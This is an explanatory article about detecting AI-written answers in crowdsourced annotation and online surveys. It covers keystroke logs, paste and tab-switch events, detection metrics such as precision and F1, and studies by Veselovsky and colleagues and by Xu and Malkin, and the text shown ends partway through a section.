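# Detecting AI-written answers in crowdsourced annotation from keystroke logs and other process evidence

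## Crowdsourced annotation and what it means to outsource it to AI

Crowdsourced annotation is the practice of paying many people through an online platform to label, rate or write about data. Companies use the results to train and test AI systems, and researchers use them to study language and behaviour. Now that chatbots such as ChatGPT are widely used, workers can have a language model do the task and submit its answer as their own. The submitted text or label often gives no clear sign of where it came from, so some of those who pay for the work record what happens on the task page while the worker answers, including key presses, pasted text and switches to other windows. What these records can prove depends first on what the task was and what help the worker took.

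### Requesters, workers and platforms

In Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* with its users, the people and companies who requested tasks were "Requesters" and those who performed them were "Workers". Research on crowd work uses the same terms. A requester posts a batch of tasks with a fee for each. A worker picks one, completes it in a web browser and submits it, and the requester either approves the work and pays or rejects it. Amazon described itself as a venue and disclaimed responsibility for screening requesters or workers.

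Mechanical Turk (MTurk) opened in 2005 and was for years the best-known platform of this kind, but it no longer exists. Amazon closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, with a notice that existing users would see no change, then announced on 25 August that it would shut the marketplace. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) give 30 September 2026 as the date of permanent closure. CloudResearch, which made a toolkit that academics used for MTurk studies, stopped running those studies the same day, according to CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026), a page promoting its own replacement. Other platforms remain open, including Clickworker and Prolific, which puts its pool at over 200,000 active participants.

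The closure affects the evidence as well as the workers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used MTurk. Much of the published work on detecting AI use, including the 2023 study of text summaries by Veselovsky and colleagues, thus describes a workforce that has since dispersed. Its methods may work on other platforms, but researchers need to measure the rates of AI use again.

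### The work and the pay

Much annotation involves no writing. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists relevance judgments, sentiment tagging and topic categorization as typical jobs, and CloudResearch also lists drawing boxes around objects in photographs, checking business records and comparing two AI answers side by side. In other tasks, workers write a summary, an explanation or an answer to an open-ended question.

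Some annotation tasks ask for both a choice and a written explanation. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for training language models, annotators compared two model responses to the same prompt. They rated their preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or declared neither response valid, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judged each pair, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Typing a 50-word explanation takes a few hundred key presses, while the rating takes a click, so the two parts of the task can leave very different amounts of evidence about how the worker produced them.

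Many of the best studies of AI use concern paid online surveys rather than annotation. Surveys use the same workers and the same kind of text box, so findings about typed answers plausibly hold for written annotation too, though they provide little evidence about labels and ratings.

Platforms usually pay by the piece, so faster workers earn more per hour. Amazon Mechanical Turk advertised this "pay-per-task model" to companies as a way to cut labour costs. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a survey designed to take five minutes, or $15 an hour. A worker who finished in half the time would earn $30 an hour, and an open text box is an obvious place to save time. Requesters often derive the fee from an hourly target. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) aimed for $12 an hour and raised the fee when a task took longer than estimated. This protects workers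 from an estimate that is too low, but those who finish early still earn more per hour.

The pay matters a great deal to many workers. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) surveyed data workers there and found that need for money was their main motive. Nearly half of the 599 who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month. Under the MTurk agreement, rejecting a worker's submission cancelled the payment. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former MTurk worker and organizer, recalls mass rejections of completed work. A worker wrongly accused of using AI can lose pay for honest work.

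Crowd workers gave hurried answers long before they had chatbots, and requesters complained about data quality on MTurk long before 2022. Now that workers can use chatbots, a hurried answer may not look careless.

### Why a requester may want unaided answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, concede that AI-assisted annotations are sometimes more accurate or coherent than purely human ones. They object that a requester who wants varied and authentic human judgments, such as what people find toxic or which of two replies they prefer, does not get them from a model. Some respondents told Velutharambath and colleagues that a requester content with model output could generate it directly and save the fee.

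The need to detect AI-written answers is clearest for a human baseline, the score that people reach on a test meant for AI systems. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions where following a rule may conflict with a goal, had crowd workers choose whether to comply, deviate or escalate in 1,200 scenarios. Seven workers judged each scenario, giving 8,400 decisions to compare with the models' decisions. If many of the workers had passed the scenarios to a chatbot, the benchmark would have compared models partly with models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, accordingly asks developers to describe what resources the human participants had, such as internet access.

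AI-written annotations may limit the quality of training data without the requester noticing. Wang and colleagues point out that some earlier preference datasets used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in place of human annotators. Such a dataset can be no better than GPT-4's judgment, and GPT-4 is known to favour its own responses. The people who built those datasets chose the model and knew its faults, but a requester whose workers secretly use a chatbot may end up with data that has similar limits without knowing it, or without knowing which model is responsible.

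Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that model text varies less than human text and reproduces the dominant patterns of its training data. In studies of people, mixing model text into a sample can exaggerate the typical answer and hide real differences between people.

### Degrees of AI involvement

Rilla and colleagues distinguish two ways participants bring AI into a study. In *partial mediation*, the participant uses a language model for parts of the task, such as translating the instructions, improving the wording or producing a response. In *full delegation*, an AI agent (a model-driven program that operates the browser) reads the pages, clicks through the consent form and fills in the answers with little or no human help. Rilla and colleagues place the two on a continuum with no clear cutoff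 between them.

For a written answer, the continuum might start with a worker who writes poor English and has a chatbot correct the spelling or translate a finished answer. A second worker drafts an opinion and asks the chatbot to reword it, perhaps so thoroughly that little of the draft survives. A third pastes the question into the chatbot and copies its whole reply into the text box, and a fourth leaves the entire task to an agent. The third case still counts as partial mediation, even though the chatbot wrote the whole answer, because "partial" refers to the worker's participation and a person is still going through the study.

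A worker outsources annotation to AI by submitting an answer that a language model produced in whole or in substantial part when the requester wanted the worker's own. Using AI for spelling help doesn't count, but the third and fourth workers are outsourcing if the requester wanted unaided answers. The second worker's case is a matter of degree and the hardest to judge from outside. Xu and Malkin put polished and wholly generated answers into a single category because they think researchers cannot tell them apart. That may be slightly too strong for keystroke logs, which record the drafting if the worker does it in the task's own text box. But a worker who drafts elsewhere and pastes in the polished version leaves the same paste in the log as someone who wrote nothing.

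Whether any of this is misconduct depends on the rules of the task. Prolific's *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?* forbids participants from using such tools unless the researcher explicitly asks them to. MTurk workers promised not to use automated methods "as a substitute for" their own intelligence or judgment, which arguably leaves room for a grammar checker. Requesters also set their own rules. Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to search the web but prohibited language models. The 420 Prolific workers whose answers made up the baseline for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could look things up with AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

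Researchers also disagree about how much AI use is acceptable. Of the 120 who gave Velutharambath and colleagues their view, 14 said that AI use is never acceptable in crowdsourcing, and 61 would accept it in some situations, most often for editing or grammar. A record of a worker leaving the page for a chatbot is therefore not evidence of a breach unless we know what instructions the worker saw.

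### Two families of evidence and how to score them

A requester who suspects outsourcing can examine the answer or how it was written. A *text classifier* estimates from the finished text alone whether a language model wrote it. *Process evidence* is a record of what the worker typed, pasted and deleted, how fast, and when the worker left the page. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* describes an automatic check for AI-assisted free text that uses process evidence. The check looks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs, and does not analyse the words.

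Many researchers use less formal methods to detect AI-generated answers. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed such answers, 28 cited an AI-like writing style, 28 cited unusually fast completion, and only five had used an automated text detector.

Any such method, including a researcher's impression of style, can be used as a test that flags some answers and passes the rest. The table shows a hypothetical pool of 100 answers.

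| True origin | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-made | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Human | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Four measures follow from it:

- **Prevalence** is the share of all answers that are AI-made, here 20 of 100, or 20%.
- **Recall** is the share of AI-made answers that the test flags, 12 of 20, or 60%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of genuine human answers that the test wrongly flags, 4 of 80, or 5%.
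- **Precision** is the share of flagged answers that really are AI-made, 12 of 16, or 75%.

The last two are easy to confuse. In this pool, a quarter of the flagged answers are human, even though the false positive rate is 5%. Precision also changes with the pool. If only 5 of the 100 answers were AI-made, a test with the same recall and false positive rate would catch 3 of them and wrongly flag about 5 of the 95 human ones, so its precision would drop below 40%. Prolific reports 98.7% precision in testing for its check on AI-assisted text. That figure depends on the share of AI-made answers in the company's test, so a requester whose pool has a smaller share should expect lower precision.

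All four measures depend on the *ground truth* in the left-hand column of the table, which is independent knowledge of who or what produced each answer. On a live platform, the requester has only the bottom row, 16 flagged and 84 not. The worker is unobserved and may lose money by admitting to AI use. A wrong answer doesn't prove AI use, because people make mistakes too, and questions of taste or opinion may have no right answer to check against. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, pastes and tab switches from 250 survey respondents, but state that they had no ground truth and that their signs of AI use are not definitive.

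In a pilot study, the researchers tried to create answers of known origin by randomly assigning 88 student volunteers either to use a language model or to do without one. The students did not show habits common among online workers, such as browsing other websites in the middle of a survey, and some submitted replies of several paragraphs that were obviously AI-written. A test tuned on this data could look more accurate than it would be in use, because the data included few cases of people leaving the page for innocent reasons and some AI text that was unusually easy to detect.

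Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, had 211 people take a survey in person and ran AI agents through the same survey. Their five best tests together flagged 2.4% of the people and every completed run by commercial agents with simple instructions. Few studies in the field have firmer ground truth, but it covers only the cases the researchers staged. People at home may look up an answer or paste in a passage, which the supervised participants had little chance to do, so the false positive rate among honest online workers could well exceed 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their tests may miss people who supplement their own answers with a language model.

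A simpler approach is to assume that a crowd sample is human. *Just Be Human* (2026), which used 914 Prolific participants as its human group, accepts that some may have used AI. It argues that this would make its results conservative, because AI answers hidden in the human group would make human and AI answers look more alike than they are. This reasoning is sound for a test fixed in advance, since each hidden AI answer that the test catches is counted as a false alarm. However, it gives only the likely direction of the error and leaves its size unknown.

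## What a task page can record about the worker

Process evidence comes from the web page where the worker does the task. A requester can add a script to that page, a small program that runs in the worker's browser. *Creating web applications for online psychological experiments* (Lukács and Haasnoot, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the script collects data while the participant works and then sends it to the researcher's server to be saved as a file.

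Each time the worker presses a key, moves the mouse or switches tabs, the browser produces an *event*, which is data describing the action. A script on the task page registers with the browser for the kinds of event it needs, then adds each one to a list with the time it occurred. The script sends the list when the worker submits the answer. Some scripts also send partial lists before then, so that the requester has a record of workers who drop out.

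### What the events contain

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for browsers, defines most of these events in a set of drafts. W3C's *UI Events* (2026) covers the keyboard and focus, W3C's *Input Events Level 2* (2026) covers changes to text, and W3C's *Clipboard API and events* (2026) covers copying and pasting. These are the events that matter most for a written answer:

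| Event | When it occurs | What a script can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Key down, key up | The worker presses or releases a key | The character or function, the physical key, and whether Shift or Control was down |
| Input | The text in the box has just changed | The kind of change (typing, pasting, deleting, undoing, correcting) and usually any new text |
| Copy, cut | The worker copies or cuts something on the task page | The selected text |
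| Paste | The worker pastes | The text on the clipboard, sometimes with its formatting |
| Mouse move, click | The worker moves or clicks the mouse | The position of the pointer |
| Focus, blur | The page or the text box gains or loses the keyboard | Which part of the page was involved |
| Visibility change | The page becomes hidden or visible | Which of the two |

A requester can use a timestamped log to compute the time between key presses, how long the worker held each key, the number of deletions, how much text each paste added, and how long the page was hidden.

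Two requesters who both report logging "pastes, deletions and tab switches" may have quite different records, because the details depend on how each writes the script. Sample code that Rilla and colleagues offer to other researchers counts an absence only if the page was hidden for more than a second. It counts every paste but keeps the text of only the last one. It also counts every Backspace event as a deletion. A browser repeats that event while the worker holds the key down, so a single long press can look like a dozen corrections.

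### A typed answer and a pasted one

Suppose a requester shows workers a proposed label and asks for a short comment. One worker types "I agree." and makes a slip on the way. An invented log of that answer might look like this, with times in seconds since the page opened and one line for each key press:

| Time | Key pressed | Text in the box afterwards |
|---:|---|---|
| 4.10 | I | I |
| 4.31 | space | I |
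| 4.52 | a | I a |
| 4.68 | g | I ag |
| 4.85 | r | I agr |
| 4.99 | r | I agrr |
| 5.61 | Backspace | I agr |
| 5.83 | e | I agre |
| 5.97 | e | I agree |
| 6.20 | . | I agree. |

The requester can rebuild the answer by starting with an empty box and applying the changes in order. The eight characters took ten presses, because one press added a wrong letter and another removed it. The longest gap, 0.62 seconds, comes just before the correction. The table leaves out many events, and a log with a key down, an input and a key up for every press, plus the Shift key for the capital letter, would have 32 lines.

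A second worker submits the same sentence by pasting it:

| Time | Event | Detail | Text in the box afterwards |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | Focus | Text box | (empty) |
| 3.20 | Visibility change | Hidden | (empty) |
| 19.84 | Visibility change | Visible | (empty) |
| 21.02 | Key down | Control | (empty) |
| 21.14 | Key down | v, with Control down | (empty) |
| 21.15 | Paste | "I agree." | (empty) |
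| 21.16 | Input | Pasted text: "I agree." | I agree. |
| 21.22 | Key up | v | I agree. |
| 21.30 | Key up | Control | I agree. |
| 24.05 | Click | Submit button | I agree. |

The input event at 21.16 is the only line needed to reconstruct the whole answer here. The worker pressed two keys, neither of which added a character. If the worker had pasted from the mouse menu instead, the log would still contain the paste and input lines, but not the four key lines. The page was hidden for 16.64 seconds before the paste.

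The two answers are identical, so a text classifier would give them the same score, but their logs are easy to tell apart. The second log is evidence only of pasting, since the worker may have copied the sentence from a chatbot or from personal notes.

Longer answers are harder to rebuild from a keystroke log because people click back into the middle of a sentence or select a phrase and replace it. For a plain text box, the events W3C specifies do not include the position of a change, and an undo event does not include the text it restores. The script therefore needs to save the cursor position or, more safely, a copy of the box's text after every change. A full record also shows when a worker pasted only to move text, because the pasted text matches a sentence cut from the same box a moment earlier.

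### What happens outside the page

The script receives events only from the task page. If the worker types a question into a chatbot in another tab or writes in a word processor, the log records neither the key presses nor what is on the screen there. Under W3C's rules, a focus event can identify a part of the page but never a part of the browser or the operating system. Leaving for a chatbot therefore produces the same log entries as leaving to check email. Rilla and colleagues warn that trying to record which pages participants visit may break legal or institutional rules.

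A page can also lose focus without becoming hidden. According to MDN's developer guide *Using the Page Visibility API*, a page counts as hidden if the worker minimizes the window, switches to another tab or covers the page completely with another program. If the worker uses another window beside the task page, the page loses focus but stays visible. A script that listens only for visibility changes will miss the switch to the other window. But focus events also have harmless causes, such as a click in the browser's address bar.

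A task page cannot record what a worker does on a second device. Looking something up on a phone leaves a period of inactivity in the log, as does rereading the instructions or thinking.

The paste event contains the pasted text but has no field for the program or website it came from. Formatted text occasionally includes a clue that plain text lacks. When the browser knows the address of the page where the text originated, W3C's draft has it expand any shortened links into full ones, so a pasted link may include the name of the site. The same draft defines an event that can notify a page, once the worker returns to it, that the contents of the clipboard have changed. In a browser that supports this event, a requester could learn that the worker had probably copied something while away, but not what it was or where it came from.

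The script runs on a computer the worker controls, and the server receives only what that computer sends. Lukács and Haasnoot recall a participant who managed to submit incomplete data as a finished experiment. They noticed that part of the file was missing, and the participant admitted it when asked. Missing data can also come from a dropped connection, so a gap in the log is a reason to ask the worker what happened.

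### Ordinary tools that change the log

Many workers write with software that enters text they did not type key by key. In the simplest case, spelling correction, the worker accepts a suggestion and the browser replaces a whole word at once. W3C gives such replacements their own label, so a script can separate them from typing and pasting. However, the label also covers auto-correct and "writing suggestions", so it does not distinguish a repaired typo from a phrase the worker had not thought of. The best hint is the length of the inserted text.

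Grammar checkers that run as browser extensions can change the text in the answer box directly, and the browser sends no event of its own for the change. The extension may generate an event itself, sometimes labelled as a paste. Depending on how the requester wrote the logging script, the text rebuilt from the log may then not match the answer, or a corrected comma may count as a paste. Browsers mark events generated by software as untrusted, so a script can tell them apart, but the mark is weak evidence of a bot because a grammar checker can also cause it.

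Dictation can produce a long answer with hardly any key presses. W3C allows speech and handwriting recognition to insert text without keyboard events. On-screen keyboards, such as those on phones, should send the usual keyboard events, but the software that turns taps into words may suppress some of them or hide which key each event represents. Choosing a suggested word adds several letters with one tap.

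Input methods for Chinese and Japanese tend to produce more key presses than characters, because the worker assembles each character in stages. In W3C's example, a worker entering the Japanese character 市 ("city") types *s* and *i*, which the software turns into the syllable し. Pressing the Convert key produces 詩 ("poem"), which has the same sound, and pressing it again produces 市. A fifth key press accepts the character, and the letters *s* and *i* appear nowhere in the answer. Accented letters can also take extra presses, though fewer. On a French keyboard, ê can take two, and the browser reports the first only as a "dead" key.

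Some careful workers draft their answers in another editor and then paste them in, perhaps because they have lost an answer when a page crashed. Their logs look like the second worker's log above.

Workers who dictate because of a disability, rely on a grammar checker in a second language, or work on phones all produce unusual logs while writing honestly. A requester who treats missing key presses as a sign of AI will probably flag these workers wrongly more often than others. Recording the device type and asking whether the worker dictated the answer would explain many such cases.

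### Logging before chatbots

Researchers were recording crowd workers' behaviour to check the quality of their work more than a decade before they worried about chatbots. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) describes these workers as having unknown or varied skills and motivations, which is why requesters had to check their work. The standard checks compared workers' answers with one another or with answers the requester already knew.

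In *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur proposed looking at how people worked as well as what they produced. Their method, *task fingerprinting*, logs clicks, scrolling, key presses and other actions on the page. They graded workers pass or fail on accuracy and used a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, to predict the grade from the log.

Kazai and Zitouni took the idea further in a 2016 study, which *MmmTurkey* (Dang, Hutson and Lease, 2016) summarizes. They had crowd workers and trained professional judges do the same three tasks, and recorded 160 features of each person's behaviour, such as the time between clicks and how often they resized the window. The judges' behaviour served as the standard for good work. The crowd workers used Clickworker's site and the judges used an in-house platform, so some of the differences between the groups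 may have come from the software.

*MmmTurkey* was a free tool that let requesters who could not program log workers' behavior. The requester built an MTurk task in a web form and ticked the "auditors" they wanted, which were ready-made scripts for recording mouse movements, clicks and tab changes. Two years later, *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018) used logs from MTurk workers who judged the relevance of search results to predict whether each label was correct. It used these predictions in combining the labels and deciding how to collect more.

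Psychologists and survey researchers worried more narrowly that participants were looking up answers or doing something else. PageFocus (2017) detected when another window or program covered a test page. A 2019 toolkit by Permut, Fisher and Oppenheimer, which Rilla and colleagues cite as a model, detected window switching and off-task behaviour in surveys built with the survey program Qualtrics. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Lukács and Haasnoot knew of no study of measures against online cheating that dealt with anything except searching for information.

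### From the quality of the work to its author

A script can record much the same events whether the goal is to predict accuracy or to detect AI-written answers, but authorship is harder to establish. A model that predicts accuracy can learn from tasks with known answers. If workers who scroll through the whole document label it more accurately, the model can use that pattern without anyone knowing why it holds, and the requester can test the prediction on new labels. The requester usually has no such ground truth for authorship.

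Quality is also a poor guide to authorship. Older methods such as fingerprinting could even reward chatbot use. If chatbot users gave the most accurate answers in the training pool, the model would learn to treat their habits as signs of good work. A conscientious worker who consults a source, drafts offline and pastes the result might score well for quality and still arouse suspicion about authorship.

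Determining who wrote an answer also requires a more detailed log. Totals can be enough to predict quality, and the sample record that Dang and colleagues print contains little more than a count of four clicks. But to see how a sentence got into the answer box, the requester needs the order of the events and the text that each one added or removed. This means keeping much more of what the worker wrote, including sentences the worker deleted before submitting.

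## Pasted text and switches away from the page

Pasting is the easiest way to get a chatbot's answer into a task page, and the worker usually has to leave the page first. Workers also paste and leave the page for innocent reasons, so a requester has to work out which pastes and departures suggest chatbot use.

### Medical summaries on MTurk

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tried to estimate how many MTurk workers were using language models half a year after ChatGPT's release. They reran a task from a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost as people retell it. Each worker condensed a medical research abstract of about 2,000 characters to roughly 100 words for $1. A chatbot can easily do this task, which is tedious for people. But the summaries need to be written by humans, because the 2019 experiment studied what people leave out when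 they summarize.

Forty-four workers wrote 48 summaries of 16 abstracts, and 46 summaries remained after the researchers removed duplicates. A script recorded the workers' key presses in the text box and everything they copied or pasted on the page.

The researchers did not know which workers had used a chatbot, so they relied on a text classifier. They trained their own because GPTZero, a commercial classifier, recognized only six of ten summaries that they had produced with ChatGPT. The human examples were the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 experiment, which predates ChatGPT. The AI examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote with the workers' instructions as the prompt. The logs show that workers had often copied those instructions, which gives some support for using them as the prompt. On held-out examples, the classifier was right 99% of the time, or 97% when the test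 used only abstracts absent from the training data.

The classifier estimated the probability that a language model had written each of the 46 new summaries. Veselovsky and colleagues counted 21 summaries (46%) as AI-made if they included every summary with a probability above 50%, and 15 (33%) if they included only those above 98%. Their published estimate of 33–46% is the range between these two results. The uncertainty from the small sample is larger than that range, with 95% confidence intervals of 20–45% for the 98% cutoff and 31–61% for the 50% cutoff.

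The keystroke logs served as a check on the classifier afterwards. With the strict cutoff, the results were:

| Classifier's verdict | Worker pasted something | Worker typed everything | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-made | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Human | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Total | 41 | 5 | 46 |

Nearly everyone pasted, so a paste alone is weak evidence of AI use here. If the classifier was right about every summary, flagging all 41 pastes would have caught all 15 AI-made summaries, but also 26 of the 31 human ones, a false positive rate of 84%. Many workers pasted for an innocent reason, copying difficult phrases or the whole abstract into the text box and editing from there.

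### Pasted source text and pasted new text

To separate these workers from chatbot users, Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much of each summary was copied from the abstract. They found the longest run of characters shared by the two texts and divided its length by the length of the abstract. The shared run is long when a worker pastes part of the abstract and trims it, and short when a person or a chatbot writes new text.

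Take an invented source of 60 characters: "The four diets produced similar weight loss after two years." Two summaries of it might compare as follows, counting spaces:

| Summary | Longest shared run | Overlap |
|---|---|---:|
| All diets produced similar weight loss. | " diets produced similar weight loss" (35 characters) | 58% |
| People lost about as much weight whichever diet they followed. | " weight " (8 characters) | 13% |

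Whoever wrote the first summary almost certainly worked from the source's wording. The second summary matches the source in a single word, which most summaries of the sentence would contain. An eight-character match with a full abstract of 2,000 characters would be an overlap of 0.4%.

Among the summaries that involved pasting, 13 had an overlap below 10%, and the classifier labelled 10 of those as AI-made. Veselovsky and colleagues concluded that these workers had pasted a language model's output rather than pieces of the abstract.

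That is probably right for most of the ten, but the measure counts only the longest run. Ten percent of a 2,000-character abstract is 200 characters, or about 30 words, so a summary made of several copied sentences of 25 words each would have a low overlap. The three low-overlap summaries that the classifier labelled human could be copied sentences like these, drafts that the workers wrote in a word processor, or AI text that the classifier missed. A requester whose script saves the content of each paste can do better by comparing the source with the original paste instead of the submitted summary, which the worker may have edited.

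### How far the two methods confirm each other

The classifier labelled none of the five typed summaries AI-made, and Veselovsky and colleagues took this as a sign that its false positive rate was low. Five summaries are too few to show that. A classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still clear all five about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual 95% standard the result rules out only false positive rates above about 45%.

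The whole table is also compatible with chance. If the classifier had chosen at random which 15 summaries to label AI-made, it would have labelled none of the five typed ones about one time in eight.

The check also assumes that workers who typed their summaries composed them. A worker can retype text from another screen, and the log will contain key presses but no paste. Distinguishing composition from transcription requires the timing of the key presses, which this check did not use.

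Another weakness is that the researchers used each method to validate the other. They used the logs to show that the classifier rarely flagged human text, assuming that typed text was human. They then used the classifier to show that the low-overlap pastes came from a chatbot. Agreement between two imperfect methods is still evidence if their errors are unrelated, but these errors may be related. The classifier's human examples included the 16 abstracts, so it would have tended to label a summary pieced together from an abstract as human for that reason alone. The link between low overlap and an AI label was therefore partly a result of the choice of human examples.

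The basic finding, that some workers used ChatGPT, is still plausible. Ten workers pasted text that had little in common with the abstract and that a classifier trained on ChatGPT's summaries flagged with high confidence, and ChatGPT seems the best explanation. The percentage is much less certain because it depends on the classifier and has little independent support from the logs. It also describes only one task, unusually well suited to chatbots, on one platform in June 2023.

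### Stricter rules for pastes

Xu and Malkin looked for patterns of copying and pasting that innocent workers would rarely produce. In July and August 2025 they surveyed 250 people in the United States about privacy and drones. All the participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform. The survey mixed multiple-choice and open questions. The open questions resemble the short explanations that annotators write, although the survey was not an annotation task.

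Their main rule flags participants who copied text from the survey at least once and also pasted text from outside it at least once, counting only passages of ten words or more. Requiring both actions avoids flagging several kinds of innocent behaviour. Someone who copies a term to look it up pastes nothing back. Someone who copies a finished answer into a grammar checker is copying their own words rather than the survey's, and someone who quotes the question in an answer pastes nothing from outside.

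Chatbots also accept pictures of a page, so a participant may paste an answer without copying the question. A second rule therefore flags anyone who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions. Xu and Malkin also searched the pasted text for traces of chatbot software. One participant's paste included the words "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button that appears when a user selects text in ChatGPT. The participant deleted the words before submitting, so they appeared only in the log.

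The survey ended by asking participants whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect their payment. Xu and Malkin also flagged everyone who said yes. The table shows the share flagged in each version of the survey. The last figure comes from reading the responses and logs individually, because the paste rules don't work where pasting is disabled.

| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected of AI use |
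|---|---|---:|---:|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, copying and pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | At least 27.5% |

In the four versions that allowed pasting, 61 participants (30.7%) copied or pasted at least once, but the stricter rules and the final question together flagged 46.

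The rules will still flag honest people who draft every answer in another program. Xu and Malkin think this is uncommon because browsers have their own spell checkers. That assumption seems reasonable for their survey, where unflagged participants typically wrote about 12 words in answer to a representative open question. It is less safe for annotation tasks that ask for a paragraph or more. Xu and Malkin suggest telling participants not to draft elsewhere, which would make such pastes rarer.

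The rule about the number of pastes also requires a task with several open-ended questions. A requester whose tasks have one text box each could count pastes across all the tasks a worker completes, but would then need to test the cutoff again.

### The gap between the platforms

The three Prolific figures correspond to four people, one person and nobody. The differences could easily be due to chance, so the survey cannot show whether length matters or whether the request not to use AI worked. Even the 8% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%.

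The gap between Prolific and MTurk is far too large to be due to chance, but it may not reflect how ordinary MTurk workers behave. Of the MTurk participants, 40.8% connected from closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the Prolific participants. Xu and Malkin read this as a possible sign of coordination. If a few people were running many accounts, the 49 responses do not represent 49 independent decisions to use a chatbot.

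Of the 46 suspects, 41 were on MTurk, while 145 of the 153 participants whom the rules cleared were on Prolific. Any comparison of suspects with the rest is therefore nearly a comparison of MTurk with Prolific. For example, suspects were more likely to claim to have operated a drone and were more comfortable with a drone filming them in their bedroom. These differences could be due to chatbots, careless clicking or the kind of people who were still on MTurk in 2025.

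### Leaving the page

Xu and Malkin also counted how often each participant switched away from the survey. Suspects did so significantly more often, as one would expect of people who paste text from elsewhere. The researchers then tested switches alone, flagging anyone who left the page at least as many times as there were open questions. The results matched those from the paste rules and self-reports for 79.9% of participants, but the F1 score was only .545.

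The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It equals 1 when a test flags every target and nobody else, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. Unlike accuracy, it gives no credit for clearing people who were never under suspicion. With 46 suspects among 199 participants, the two published scores imply these counts:

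| | Many switches | Few switches | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspected of AI use | 24 | 22 | 46 |
| Not suspected | 18 | 135 | 153 |
| Total | 42 | 157 | 199 |

The test flagged 42 people, of whom 24 were suspects, a precision of 57%. There were 46 suspects in total, so its recall was 52%. Its accuracy of 79.9% is higher only because most participants were not suspects. A test that flagged nobody would have been right about 153 of the 199 participants, or 76.9%.

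Even these figures may overstate performance, because they are measured against suspicion under the paste rules. Pasting from outside usually requires leaving the page, so pastes and page switches partly measure the same action.

Survey respondents were leaving the page long before chatbots were available. Baier and Fuchs (2020), in *Page switching in mixed-device web surveys*, logged absences in three German surveys in 2018 and found that between 11% and 33% of respondents left at least once. They cite an earlier survey of computer users in which 40% left, for an average of 86 seconds. Leaving was not clearly related to answer quality. Smartphone users were less than half as likely to leave as people on computers or tablets, so a requester who applies one cutoff to everybody will flag more computer users, regardless of what they did while away.

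The best evidence on where people go when they leave the page comes from *Who's cheating on your survey?* (Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz et al., 2022). The researchers gave political knowledge questions to members of a German panel whose devices ran software that recorded the address of every website they visited, which a task page cannot do. In at least one of several surveys, 66% of respondents visited another site before finishing. The researchers could confirm that 35% of these people had looked up an answer. Most of the other visits were to search engines, video sites, social media, email and online shops.

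Leaving the page had a precision of about 35% as a test for looking up answers, on questions that gave people an obvious reason to look things up. The figure is for respondents across several surveys and dates from 2017, so it does not transfer directly to chatbot use in annotation, but it does show that requesters should expect many innocent absences. An absence is more informative when the worker returns and immediately pastes a long passage, though most of the evidence then comes from the paste.

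### Clicks and completion time

Mouse clicks told Xu and Malkin nothing. Suspects averaged 71.8 over the survey and everyone else 69.1.

Xu and Malkin expected chatbot users to finish sooner than other participants, but the median completion time was 606.5 seconds for suspected chatbot users and 372 seconds for the others. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .118). The result therefore does not establish that chatbot users are slower, but it also gives no support to the idea that they are faster.

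Xu and Malkin suggest that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. Moving text back and forth takes time, which matters more when the answer is only about a dozen words. The MTurk participants may also have been working on several tasks at once, in which case the difference reflects the platform more than the chatbot.

Munzert and colleagues found a clearer slowdown for ordinary web searches. Questions that people looked up took over a minute longer at the median than questions they answered honestly. Even so, a statistical model that combined response time with facts about the respondent and the question reached only 60% precision and 60% recall, because people are slow for too many other reasons. A minimum completion time can still catch workers who click through at random, but it is a poor way to find those who consult a chatbot.

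### Other evidence about the flagged answers

Xu and Malkin had no ground truth, so they derived their rules by reading the same responses they then applied them to. They report that the rules caught every response that had looked AI-written in this review, but that is not an independent test. Other features of the answers offer some outside support.

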